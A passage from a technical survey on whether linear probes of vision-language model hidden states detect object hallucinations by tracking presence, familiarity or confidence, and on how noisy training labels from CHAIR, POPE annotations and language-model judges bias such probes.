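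Familiarity probably matters less in the usual caption tests than in tests about people on Wikipedia, who range from celebrities to people whose pages hardly anyone reads. COCO's 80 categories are all everyday things, so testing the effect of familiarity in images requires rare objects. The dependence on wording may matter less too, since models write their captions in ordinary, fluent prose. Association is still as strong a cue, and caption data has no equivalent of negation to reverse its relation to the label, so a probe trained on ordinary captions is like one trained only on affirmative statements about cities.

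## Does the signal in vision-language models reflect familiarity or confidence?

A direction that tracks familiarity would give low scores to rare objects, even those in plain view. A caption that correctly mentioned a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, would score lower than one that correctly mentioned a dog that was just as easy to see. A caption that mentioned a dog would also score high when there was no dog in the image.

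For confidence, the test is to compare objects about which the model is equally confident. If the score $s$ contains nothing but confidence $C$, it can't improve on a guess from $C$ alone:

$$\Pr(\text{present} \mid s, C) = \Pr(\text{present} \mid C)$$

A score that doesn't improve on that guess might still track presence, because holding confidence fixed also removes the visual evidence that the score and confidence share.

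### A direction learned without labels

*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) comes closest to making both comparisons. It checks each object with two scores while a model writes a caption. The first, called self-asking, is the probability the model gives to "yes", or P(yes), when it is shown the image without the caption and asked "Is there a X in this image?" The second comes from the scorer, a linear probe on the hidden state at the first token of the object's name, and a high score means a likely hallucination. Because that state comes from the object word itself, the scorer can rate "fork" and "knife" differently at the same point in a caption, which TruthPrInt and TruthLens cannot do.

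The scorer's training labels come from four signals instead of human annotations:

- Image dependence measures how much the hidden state at the object word changes when a gray image replaces the photograph: $S_1 = 1 - \cos(h(I), h(I^\circ))$. A low value suggests that the word owes little to the image.
- Novelty, or unusual representation, compares the state with the ten most similar states $h_j$ from object mentions in other images: $S_2 = -\frac{1}{10}\sum_j \cos(h, h_j)$. A high value means that the state resembles nothing in the detector's memory.
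- Visual drift measures how much of the hidden state lies along the six main directions of the image tokens, and how far this share has fallen since the caption began.
- Hesitation is the entropy of the next-word distribution that the output layer gives when applied to a late hidden state just before the object word.

Wang and Lai rank all mentions on each signal and add up the ranks. They label the riskiest 12.5% as hallucinated and the safest half as real, and leave out the rest. They then fit a logistic regression to these labels and refit it ten times, each time on labels based partly on its previous ranking.

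They tested four open models on COCO and on AMBER, a set of 1,004 images with a much wider range of objects. On development images, the scorer's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.89, compared with 0.90 to 0.95 for self-asking. Even a probe trained on the official annotations reached only about 0.92 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, roughly the same as self-asking. The overall scores therefore give no reason to think the direction contains more than the model's confidence.

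### Rare objects and the novelty signal

Wang and Lai call a category rare if it has at most five mentions in a test run. The captions mention 273 to 337 categories on AMBER, but only 78 or 79 on COCO. The table gives the share of mentions that belong to rare categories, with ranges across the four models.

| Mentions | AMBER | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5–8% | 2–4% |
| Riskiest 12.5% by novelty | 29–50% | 6–16% |
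| Riskiest 12.5% by all four signals | 13–23% | 1–10% |

On AMBER, these figures imply that the novelty score places at least 45% of mentions of rare objects in its highest-risk group, but at most about 10% of mentions of common objects. Between 52% and 67% of the rare objects in that group are in the image. We would expect a score that tracks familiarity to flag rare objects that are present.

However, much of this bias follows from how the signal works. A category with five mentions can supply at most four of the ten neighbors, so at least six must come from other categories, which are usually less similar. Novelty therefore measures how rare a category is in the detector's memory, which may differ from how rare it was in the vision-language model's training data.

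To interpret the 52% to 67%, we also need to know what share of all rare mentions are hallucinations. If it is about 40%, a flagged rare mention is no more likely to be false than any other rare mention. If it is only 15%, novelty still distinguishes real from invented objects among the rare ones, and its bias only makes the threshold too strict for them.

It is also unclear how much the bias affects the scorer. Adding the other three signals dilutes it, but on AMBER, rare categories are still overrepresented among the mentions labeled as hallucinated, and the scorer could learn that pattern. The scorer doesn't seem to benefit much from novelty on AMBER, since removing that signal slightly raised its AUROC for three of the four models, though it lowered the AUROC by 0.08 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On COCO, a LLaVA scorer trained on novelty alone had an AUROC of 0.39, so it tended to rank real objects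 as riskier than invented ones.

Treating reports of rare objects as suspect can still catch real errors. *DASH* (2025) searches for images that lead a model to report an object that isn't there. It found more of these images for rare categories than for categories with tens of thousands of examples in OpenImages, a large collection of labeled photographs. PaliGemma reported ptarmigans in mountain landscapes and abstract art. A probe trained on such errors could improve its score by learning which objects are rare. In Cheang and colleagues' text-only tests, a person's popularity similarly predicted errors about them.

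Familiarity with an image protects against hallucination less than one might expect. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025), a paper on training bias, reports that LLaVA-1.5 invented many objects when it wrote new captions for images from its own training data, although the captions it had learned from contained almost no invented objects.

### Crossing rarity with presence

The way to separate familiarity from presence is to test rare and common objects, each both present and absent. With a threshold fixed in advance, the two accounts predict different errors:

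| Object | If the score tracks presence | If the score tracks familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Common, present | Few errors | Few errors |
| Common, absent | Few errors | Many missed hallucinations |
| Rare, present | Few errors | Many false alarms |
| Rare, absent | Few errors | Few errors |

Error rates alone would miss a small influence of familiarity, one that shifts scores without pushing them across the threshold. The average scores in the four cells are more sensitive. Let $s$ be higher for objects the probe considers real, and code presence and familiarity as +1 or −1, as in the weighted sum at the start. The weights on presence and familiarity are then

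$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(\bar s_{CP} - \bar s_{CA}) + (\bar s_{RP} - \bar s_{RA})\right], \qquad \gamma = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(\bar s_{CP} - \bar s_{RP}) + (\bar s_{CA} - \bar s_{RA})\right]$$

where $C$ and $R$ stand for common and rare, and the second letter for present or absent. If the two differences inside the formula for $\alpha$ are unequal, the probe is better at detecting presence for one kind of object than for the other.

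The comparison is only fair if the rare objects are as easy to see as the common ones. *Watch Closely* (2025) shows that the model's output probabilities shift as a car in a picture shrinks while a person stays the same size. If the rare objects in a test were mostly small, a probe that tracks presence would make more errors on them and look like one that tracks familiarity. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* offers a precedent for matching size, though for a different purpose. It used only target objects that fill 5% to 25% of the image, and chose the least frequent one when several qualified. Matching should also cover blur and occlusion. Absent objects have no size to match, but rare and common ones should fit their scenes equally well, or the test will mix familiarity with expectation.

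It is hard to collect examples of rare, absent objects from generated captions, because models seldom mention them unprompted. Researchers could ask the model about these objects directly, or write them into the caption and record the hidden state at the object word. But a probe may respond differently to a false statement supplied by someone else than to the model's own mistake.

No published study seems to have run this control on a trained probe, though Wang and Lai's analysis of rare categories comes closest. Their AMBER runs contain a few hundred rare mentions per model, enough for a rough first version without matching for size. With 100 mentions in a cell and an error rate of 30%, the standard error is under 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large bias.

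### Comparing objects at equal confidence

For confidence, Wang and Lai do have a direct test. They sorted mentions into bins by P(yes) and measured how well self-asking distinguished real objects from hallucinations within each bin. They then did the same with a combined score,

$$r = 0.7\,R(1 - p) + 0.3\,R(s)$$

where $p$ is P(yes), $s$ is the scorer's output and $R$ is a mention's rank. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the bins on COCO.

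| Model | Self-asking | Self-asking and hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.50–0.77 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.49–0.87 | 0.60–0.90 |

Confidence still varies slightly within the bins, since self-asking would otherwise score 0.50 in all of them. This variation can't easily explain the improvement, though, because the combined score is compared with the exact P(yes), not just the bin. The hidden states must contain useful information that P(yes) lacks.

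The scorer also does well on its own for objects that the model affirms (P(yes) of at least 0.5). It placed 68% to 82% of the hallucinations in this group among the riskiest 35% of all mentions, compared with 17% to 29% of the real objects. This comparison is looser because the affirmed hallucinations probably have a lower average P(yes) than the affirmed real objects.

The additional information makes only a small difference. On COCO, adding the scorer to self-asking raised the AUROC from 0.896 to 0.919 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and by about 0.01 for the other three models. At the same number of rejected mentions, the combined score let through 22 fewer hallucinations than self-asking alone across all four models, with a 95% interval of 6 to 39. On AMBER, it let through 8 fewer, which could be chance.

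CLOSE goes back and rewrites the text whenever it rejects an object. With a target of rejecting 20% of mentions, it reduced LLaVA's hallucinated mentions on 500 COCO images from 431 to 183 and lost 50 of 1,232 real ones. Self-asking alone left 210 hallucinated mentions and lost 76 real ones, while the scorer alone left 223 and lost 90. Most of the benefit therefore comes from asking the model a direct question.

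### What still varies at equal confidence

In Wang and Lai's data, the share of mentions that are hallucinated rises from 3–8% in the first third of a caption to 21–41% in the last. In tests by Chen and colleagues, position alone had an AUROC of 0.85 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Self-asking leaves out the caption, so P(yes) does not directly reflect position, and two mentions with the same P(yes) can come from very different places in a caption. Any information about position in the hidden states can therefore improve the combined score.

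Another sign that the LLaVA scorer uses position comes from visual drift, one of the four signals that supply its labels. In LLaVA's captions, drift hardly separates real from hallucinated mentions at the same position, yet removing it hurt the scorer more than removing any other signal. This suggests that the scorer learned position from drift. On Qwen3-VL-8B, drift was close to useless on COCO, and adding the scorer to self-asking helped about half as much as it did for LLaVA. The scorer was not compared with self-asking combined with position, and only an improvement over that combination would be evidence of something beyond confidence and position.

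Another difference is that the scorer's hidden state comes from the middle of the caption and can reflect expectations from the earlier text. When Wang and Lai added the caption so far to the question, the share of hallucinations that the models affirmed rose by 6 to 10 percentage points, while the share for real objects changed by at most 2. Expectations from the text therefore affect a model's confidence, and controlling for P(yes) without the caption does not control for them.

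The kind of object varies too. If models often invent handbags and rarely invent people, a direction that partly encodes the object's category could help separate hallucinated mentions from real ones. Two-dimensional maps of Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states suggest that category doesn't explain all of the separation, because in the middle layers hallucinated mentions form small clusters beside real mentions of the same category. Such maps can distort distances, so an AUROC calculated within each category would be better evidence.

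Finally, some of the hallucinations may be scoring errors. Of the 440 that the official COCO script counted for Qwen3-VL-8B, 127 were miscounts, such as "orange" counted as a fruit when it meant the color. Hidden states can differ between a color and a fruit even if they contain no information about what is in the picture.

### More than one kind of confidence

P(yes) is only one measure of confidence. If it is noisy, the hidden states could improve on it by adding a second noisy measure of confidence. In text-only models, different measures can disagree. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the probability of the answer's tokens explained only about 8% of the variation in the confidence a model stated, while hidden states explained much more. Holding token probability fixed would therefore leave most of the variation in stated confidence.

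*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared four measures in the same conversations. Language models answered a factual question, and the user then asked again, agreed, or suggested another answer. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy stayed the same or improved. The probability of the answer's wording often rose at the same time. P(True), the probability the model gives that its own answer is true, barely changed unless the user proposed a wrong answer. When the model accepted that answer, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average.

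The fourth measure was a linear probe that Tran trained to predict whether the model's first answers were correct, then applied unchanged to its second answers. The probe's score rose when the model switched to the right answer and fell when it switched to a wrong one, as a truth score should. But it also rose on 79 of the 80 questions where the model kept a wrong answer when asked again. Tran concludes that on this model, the probe tracks whether an answer persists rather than whether it is true.

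That conclusion depends mostly on the wrong answers that stayed the same. Part of the rise could be a shift common to all second answers, since the probe was trained only on first answers, although a control with shuffled labels did not reproduce the full effect. The result held for Qwen2.5-7B on questions left out of the probe's training, and Llama-3-8B's results gave some support after Tran cleaned up its answers. It did not hold on new questions for the other four models. A probe trained on correctness can therefore track whether an answer persists, but there is little evidence that this is typical.

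In vision-language models, the advantage of hidden states over confidence depends heavily on how one measures confidence. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting whether five models would answer correctly. P(True) had an average AUROC of only 0.56, asking a model to state its certainty gave 0.66, and a probe on the hidden state just before the answer reached 0.77. But Wang and Lai's self-asking, which is also a way of asking the model, reached at least 0.90 on the narrower task of checking single objects.

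A model can also be confident in everything that follows from a mistake. *You Only Think Once* (2026) describes models that misread an axis label or an angle in a math problem and then reason consistently from the error, giving each token a high probability. A linear probe on their middle layers predicted whether the answer was correct with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.86. Weighting eight sampled answers by token-based confidence improved accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points over a simple majority vote. Weighting them by the probe, and also cutting off repetitive text, improved it by 0.9 to 1.3 points. The probe seems to provide information beyond token probability, but it predicts whether a whole solution is correct, which is a different task from detecting whether an object is present.

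### Predicting an error before there is a claim

Some probes make their prediction before the model has written anything. Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, gave eight models 10,000 pairs of images and questions from six benchmarks, about two-thirds of them yes/no questions. GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer and gave it one label, hallucinated or not. It matched the consensus of three people on 97% of a sample of 200. Small neural networks then learned to predict the label from one of three internal states:

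- the average output of the image encoder
- the language model's hidden state at the last visual token
- its hidden state at the last token of the question, just before the answer

At the final layer, the state after the question gave an average AUROC of 0.87. Seven of the eight models scored between 0.90 and 0.93, while FastVLM-7B scored only 0.61.

A prediction made before the model answers estimates the risk of an error. For a yes/no question about an object, the error label depends on both whether the object is present and what the model is about to answer. A direction that tracks only presence would not be enough to predict that label unless nearly all the errors were of one type. For longer answers, a single label also does not identify which claim is wrong.

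The two image-based states predict the risk of a wrong answer with an average AUROC of 0.69 each, even though neither contains the question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, and the visual tokens come before it, so these states can't represent whether the answer will be true. They probably predict risk because certain kinds of images come with harder questions. Kogilathota and colleagues sort the questions into eight domains, with average error rates from 6% to 47%. Ranking questions only by the average error rate of their domain gives an AUROC of about 0.64.

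The state after the question still reached an AUROC of about 0.86 within the two largest domains, so differences between domains do not fully explain the signal. But other features of the question could contribute to it. In three of the models, this state already gave an AUROC of 0.86 at the first layer tested, where the network has had little opportunity to compare the question with the image. On questions about video and the order of events, which had the highest error rate, the average AUROC was 0.46. The validation set contained only about 34 of these questions, so the true value may not be below chance.

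It is also unclear how well the method works on questions about objects. Kogilathota and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.88 for object-related questions and 0.80 for attribute-related ones. However, their tables are inconsistent about which category has 3,493 questions and which has 1,622, so the labels may be switched.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried to make this kind of probe depend more on the image. They argue that a probe trained on ordinary hidden states cannot tell whether an answer comes from the image or from language alone, because it has never seen the contrast. They therefore ran each training question twice, once with its image and once with a black one. For every question the model had answered correctly, they added a penalty to the training objective:

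$$\max\left(0,\; m - (\hat p_{\text{real}} - \hat p_{\text{black}})\right)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the probe's estimate that the answer is correct, and $m$ is the margin by which the estimate for the real image should exceed the estimate for the black one. When in use, the probe receives only the hidden state for the real image.

The penalty raised the average AUROC by 2 to 3 percentage points, to 0.79, which is evidence against the strongest version of their argument. If the finished probe needs only one ordinary hidden state, that state already contained the useful information, and ordinary training didn't push the probe enough to use it. The improvement also doesn't prove that the probe now checks the answer against the image, because it could satisfy the penalty partly by detecting black images.

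The improvement was largest on medical images and college-level problems, and smallest on POPE. Khanmohammadi and colleagues think that on POPE a probe can learn to detect hallucinations "largely from language priors".

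## How much of the signal comes from the labels?

In most of the work described so far, software produced the probes' training labels, and nobody checked each one against the image. Some of the labels are wrong. These errors may only weaken the resulting direction, or they may change where it points, depending on which objects are mislabeled.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose a model mentions 1,000 objects. Of these, 800 are real and expected, 100 are real but unexpected, and 100 are invented. For simplicity, all the invented ones are expected. A labeler counts an object as hallucinated if a written description of the image omits it. The descriptions omit 5% of the real, expected objects and 30% of the real, unexpected ones.

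| Mentions | Labeled real | Labeled hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Real, expected | 760 | 40 |
| Real, unexpected | 70 | 30 |
| Invented | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 830 | 170 |

Of the 170 objects labeled hallucinated, 70 (41%) are actually in the image. These labeling errors also reverse the link between expectation and hallucination. The share of objects labeled hallucinated is 16% for expected objects and 30% for unexpected ones, but the share actually hallucinated is 11% for expected objects and zero for unexpected ones.

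To see what this does to a direction, let the hidden state be $h = Pu + Ev$ plus terms unrelated to the labels. Here $P$ and $E$ are +1 or −1, as before, and $u$ and $v$ are the directions along which the model stores presence and expectation. The difference of means then depends on the labels as follows:

| Labels | Difference of means |
|---|---|
| Correct | $2.00u - 0.22v$ |
| 70 mistakes spread at random over the real objects | $1.18u - 0.13v$ |
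| 70 mistakes made by the descriptions | $1.18u + 0.18v$ |

Random labeling mistakes shrink the vector by 41% but don't change its direction, so the probe would rank objects in the same order. With little training data, though, the smaller difference is harder to detect, so random mistakes still do some harm. The mistakes in the descriptions flip the sign of the weight on expectation, so the probe gives unexpected objects lower truth scores.

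An ordinary test would not reveal this, because its labels usually come from the same labeler. Let $c$ be the share of labeled hallucinations that are really correct mentions, and assume the other label is always right. If a score has a true AUROC of $A$ and doesn't distinguish the mislabeled objects from other real ones, its measured value is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1-c)(A-0.5)$$

In the example, a perfect detector of presence would score only 0.79, while one that also ranked real, unexpected objects as riskier than real, expected ones would score 0.86. If the mistakes were random, this extra ranking would not raise the score.

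The omission rates of 5% and 30% are made up, and the real bias could be in the opposite direction. Someone describing a kitchen with an elephant in it would probably mention the elephant before the sink. So researchers have to establish the direction of the bias for each kind of labeler.

### Reference descriptions and word matching

TruthPrInt labels an object hallucinated when the reference description omits it, so this problem directly affects its training data. References can also cause real errors to be missed. In an example from *ALOHa* (2024), which proposes a replacement for CHAIR, a caption wrongly calls an object a table. One reference calls the object a "wooden surface" and also mentions the table it stands on, so CHAIR counts "table" as correct.

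CHAIR was meant to measure how often a captioning model hallucinates, and a few errors matter little for that purpose. But researchers also use its classifications of single words as training labels, as in *MetaToken* (2024), which describes an early hallucination detector for image descriptions. If the errors in those labels share a recognizable pattern, a probe can learn that pattern.

Wang and Lai found that the most frequent miscounts, besides the color "orange", are "seated", which the official script reduces to "seat" and counts as a chair, and "tied", which it counts as a necktie. The script also counts objects that a caption explicitly says are absent. These miscounts were far more common for the three Qwen models they tested than for LLaVA-1.5-7B, partly because the Qwen captions use such words often and are 1.7 to 3.6 times as long. Comparisons of probes across models may therefore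 reflect differences in wording.

Chen and colleagues left the word "orange" out of their main analyses, and their main findings held when they put it back. This is reassuring about the untrained scores they studied, but a trained probe is more vulnerable because it could easily learn to tell a color or a verb from the name of an object.

For Qwen3-VL-8B, 29% of the words labeled as hallucinations were miscounts. By the formula above, a score that treats these words like any other correct word could reach at most 0.86 on such labels. TruthLens reached 0.915 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with labels made in much the same way as CHAIR's. If those labels contained a similar share of miscounts, part of the 0.915 would have to come from distinguishing the miscounts from other correct words.

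### Mistakes in the image annotations

POPE avoids word matching but takes its answers from COCO's annotations. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 of POPE's images by consensus. The table shows how many of the original labels they found wrong or ambiguous.

| POPE's answer | How the object was chosen | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | From the annotations | 9.3% | 13.8% |
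| No | At random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No | By frequency | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No | By co-occurrence | 2.2% | 7.3% |

The wrong "no" answers mostly involve objects that are hard to see, such as people behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. They are more common for expected objects. This is to be expected even if annotators are equally careful with every object, because an object that usually appears in such a scene is more likely to be there unnoticed. A probe using these labels would be trained on expected objects that are present but marked absent, and could learn to lean towards "no" for them. This is the opposite of the bias in the example above.

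In most of the wrong "yes" answers, annotators mistook one thing for a lookalike, such as parsley on a plate for broccoli, or a mouse and keyboard for a laptop. They may have guessed from context, as a model would, so a probe trained on their labels could learn to treat expected objects as present. It isn't clear which of the two biases is larger.

These mistakes can't explain most of the effect of expectation on the models themselves. InstructBLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower for co-occurring absent objects than for random ones. The additional wrong or ambiguous labels would account for only about 4 of those points, even if every one had counted against the model.

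The relabeling did change which models look best. These are 6 of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein compared, with F1 scores averaged over the three versions of the benchmark:

| Model | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 (1) | 91.3 (10) |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 (3) | 94.2 (1) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7 (4) | 91.1 (12) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 89.3 (7) | 89.8 (16) |
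| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 (12) | 94.1 (2) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4 (14) | 92.9 (4) |

The models that fell are mostly the ones that often answer "yes". InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" to 54% of POPE's questions and InternVL2.5-78B to 44%. The correct answer is "yes" for half of POPE's questions, but for only 43% after the labels were corrected and ambiguous questions were removed. The original labels had, for example, counted "yes" as correct when the question asked about a motorcycle and the image showed a scooter.

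For hallucination probes, the annotation error rate among apparent hallucinations matters more than the overall rate, and it is much higher. *DASH* rechecked the 137 cases in which PaliGemma had said "yes" and COCO's annotations said "no". The object was in the image in 35 cases, 31 were ambiguous, and only 71 (52%) were clear hallucinations.

It may seem odd that 26% of these labels were wrong when Neuhaus and Hein found mistakes in only 1.7% of all "no" labels. The reason is that a model says "yes" much more often when the object is there. If $e$ is the share of "no" labels that are wrong, $t$ the rate at which the model says "yes" to objects that annotators missed, and $f$ the rate at which it says "yes" to absent objects, then

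$$\text{share of apparent hallucinations that are real objects} = \frac{e\,t}{e\,t + (1-e)f}$$

With $e = 1.7\%$, $t = 50\%$ and $f = 2.5\%$, the share is 26%, which matches the recheck. A better model has fewer true hallucinations, so label mistakes make up a larger share. If $f$ fell to 1%, the share would rise to 46%.

Caption probes have the same problem, because their training data includes only objects that the model mentioned. With 26% of the hallucination labels wrong, a score that doesn't distinguish real objects the annotators missed from other real objects can generally reach at most 0.87. A score that reflects the strength of the visual evidence would exceed that limit without having learned anything about annotators, because annotators tend to miss small or half-hidden objects, and the visual evidence for those is also weaker.

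### Language models as judges

For open-ended answers, researchers often use a language model to judge whether each answer is correct. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026), which trains detectors on text-only models, compared GPT-5 mini's judgments with human labels for 1,853 TruthfulQA answers and found that they agreed on 95.3%. GPT-5 mini rejected 83 of the 980 answers that people had marked correct (8.5%), but accepted only 4 of the 873 they had marked wrong.

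The rejected answers were typically right but hedged or incomplete. A model that hedges is often unsure, so a probe trained on these verdicts could improve its score by detecting low confidence.

The judge's mistakes also matter more when hallucinations are rare. About half of the answers in the audit were wrong. If only 10% had been wrong, the same judge would have rejected about 100 wrong answers and 76 correct ones out of every 1,000, so 43% of the answers it labeled hallucinated would have been correct. That is slightly worse than in the example with the reference descriptions.

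The 95.3% also comes from a favorable sample. Fujikawa and Sato had the judge reconsider every answer it first rejected, this time without the reference answer, and discarded the ones it now accepted, which were 147 of the original 2,000 answers. If people had considered all 147 correct, the judge's first verdict would have been wrong on 20% of correct answers. On SQuAD, one of the datasets they used for their detectors, the same procedure discarded 18% to 25% of the answers, presumably including many of the hardest ones.

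Other audits report similar agreement between judges and people. Kogilathota and colleagues' judge matched the human consensus on 97% of their sample, and the judge in *CrossHallu* (2026) matched people on 91.1% of 180 answers. In *ClinHallu* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions about images, the judge gave the same verdict as the human annotators on 94.0% of answers, close to the 96.2% on which two annotators agreed.

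But an agreement rate can hide a pattern in the disagreements. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of invented software packages and functions, the judge agreed with people on 94% of 138 responses. In most of the disagreements, the model had used a real package but made up one of its functions. If a probe's test contained many such cases, the 94% would be a poor guide to the quality of its labels.

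The judges' instructions also affect the labels. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared two prompts for the same judges. When the prompt asked about faithfulness, the judges often gave the label "hallucinated" to answers that people considered factually correct. When it asked about factual correctness, their labels were generally closer to the human ones. Some of the apparent error is therefore a difference in how "hallucination" is defined.

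Judges have a harder time with images. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025), in *HalDec-Bench*, collected human labels for about 104,000 caption sentences and had vision-language models rate how well each sentence fit its image. The best one, Gemini 3 Pro, had an average AUROC of 0.80. Two of the biases they found could easily carry over to a probe:

- The judges tended to rate sentences near the start of a caption as correct whether or not they were. Labels from such a judge would exaggerate the link between late position and hallucination.
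- The judges favored captions by the same model. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.86 on captions by LLaVA-NeXT but 0.54 on its own. Its own mistakes seem to be hard for everyone, since no other judge did better than 0.62 on them, so self-preference is probably only part of the reason.

### When the text gives the label away

In some text benchmarks, the wording alone reveals the label. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detection methods on six collections of questions and answers. In four of the collections, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. They measured how much the wording reveals with a baseline called TxtEmb, which compares the words of the hallucinated answer $r_{\text{hal}}$ with those of the reference answer $r_{\text{ref}}$ and never touches the model:

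$$s = \cos\left(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

A tf-idf vector counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rare ones. A baseline using these vectors had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, whose answer pairs come from ChatGPT.

The baseline's 0.98 is weaker evidence against probes than it looks, because the baseline can compare each answer with the reference answer, which an ordinary detector would not have. The score counts against a probe only to the extent that the prompt also gives the model the reference answer. The better evidence is that Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, which uses the differences between hidden states at several layers, fell from 0.96 on HaluEval to 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

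Two collections contain only freely written answers, and the probes did well on one but not the other. On HaluBench, DRIFT and an older linear probe called SAPLMA both scored about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 over twelve models. On RAGTruth, where people had marked the statements that a set of retrieved passages didn't support, the two probes scored 0.47 and 0.46. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method was near chance there.

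HaluBench's labels reportedly come from a language model, but two problems weaken the case that hidden states predict an automatic judge's verdicts and fail on human ones. First, the reported scores conflict. TxtEmb, which compares words, scores about 0.50 on freely written answers in the text but 0.77 on HaluBench in the results table, so the probes' lead over it may be 0.14 instead of 0.41. Second, one method in the table scores 0.78, well above chance, on RAGTruth, which has human labels.

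The other is that *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) got good results on RAGTruth. Its authors had a language model read the passages, the question and the finished answer, then fitted a linear probe to the average of the model's middle-layer states over the answer. The AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89 across four reader models. They trained on 15,090 labeled answers, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500, about 400 of them for training, and DRIFT has 49,164 inputs on its main model. Even with their larger training set, Rathmayr and colleagues found that a probe on the full hidden state nearly memorized the data unless they restricted the probe. Near-chance results from 400 examples are therefore weak evidence that the signal is missing.

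### Checking the labels

One remedy is a second labeler that works differently from the first. DASH uses an object detector and discards an image if the detector finds even faint signs of the object. When people checked a sample of the remaining images in which PaliGemma reported the object, 5.2% did contain it and 7.8% were ambiguous, compared with 26% and 23% of the images counted as PaliGemma's false positives on POPE. But strict filtering also removes images in which an object's absence is hard to establish, and a probe's behavior may be most informative on those images.

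A second labeler helps only to the extent that its mistakes are independent of the first's. Two labelers that each miss 30% of the unexpected objects will both miss 9% of them if their mistakes are unrelated, but up to 30% if the same objects are hard for both. Repetition can therefore add little. In an audit of answers about heart disease guidelines, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found that 26% of the items flagged in one arm of the experiment were real hallucinations, and that this rose to only 56% for items flagged in all four arms.

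Having two sets of labels also helps only if a study uses both. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) labeled a language model's answers by their similarity to the reference answers and also with a judge. The two methods disagreed mostly on borderline answers, such as paraphrases that go a little beyond the source. The team then trained its probes only on the judge's verdicts.

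People can instead settle the disagreements. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) used human adjudicators wherever GPT or Gemini disagreed with the original label in two collections of summaries. The adjudicators chose "hallucinated" in 83% of the conflicts in one collection and 73% in the other, and both models were more accurate under the new labels. Some of that increase was guaranteed, because where both models had disagreed with the original label, changing it could only raise their accuracy. The larger limitation is that nobody rechecked the cases where both models agreed with the original label. If an annotator and two models all mistake parsley for broccoli, the mistake stays. Neuhaus and Hein avoided this by relabeling everything, which is feasible for 500 images. For a larger set of captions, people could at least check every mention labeled hallucinated, since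 that group is small and contains a large share of the mistakes.

A third option is to train under one labeling convention and test under another. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) retested detectors that had scored well when the labels came from ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Many did much worse with labels from a language-model judge, which agreed more closely with human judgments. The earlier success of one detector, eRank, had depended largely on how ROUGE assigns labels, and its score fell by 30.6% and 36.4% in two comparisons.

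Rathmayr and colleagues explain that their own probe needs such a test because RAGTruth's training and test answers follow the same annotation convention. A high score on the test set therefore can't show whether the probe tracks the passages' support for an answer or the annotators' habits. Without retraining, the probe's AUROC on HaluEval was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries.

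They take the result on questions as evidence against the narrowest version of the worry, and the weaker results as a reason not to rule it out. The result on questions may be less independent than it seems. On RAGTruth's questions, an answer's length alone predicts hallucination with an AUROC of 0.71. If the invented answers in HaluEval are also longer than the correct ones, a probe that had partly learned length would transfer well. Changing the convention reveals only the patterns that the two conventions don't share. A drop in the score can also come from the change of task, as it may have for dialogue, which RAGTruth doesn't contain.

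## When an expected object is missing, what do the internal states show?

Suppose someone erases only the dog from a photograph of a woman in a park holding a dog's leash. The rest of the scene still makes a dog about as likely as before. A direction that tracks presence should give "dog" a lower score in the edited photograph than in the original, while one that tracks only expectation should give it nearly the same score.

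### What stays the same in an edited pair

In the weighted sum from the start, the terms for expectation and familiarity cancel, because the scene and the object's name are the same in both photographs. The remaining difference between the two scores is

$$s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{edited}} = 2\alpha + \delta\,\Delta C + \kappa + \text{noise}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on presence, $\Delta C$ is the change in the model's confidence, and $\kappa$ is any effect of the edit other than removing the object. If a score depends only on expectation and the edit has no side effects, the difference is zero on average, and the original scores higher in about half of the pairs. Comparing scores within pairs needs no threshold. Accuracy on the edited images alone is much less informative, because a probe can be highly accurate there just by tending to answer "absent".

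The comparison separates presence from expectation but not from confidence, which does not cancel out. It also covers only objects that fit their scene, so testing every combination of presence and expectation would require out-of-place objects as well.

### A black box over one object

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* uses POPEv2, a benchmark that pairs original images with edited versions. The researchers took 500 images from COCO's training set, which many vision-language models are trained on, and covered one object in each with a black rectangle. People checked that the object was no longer visible. The researchers then asked whether the object was in the original image and whether it was in the masked one.

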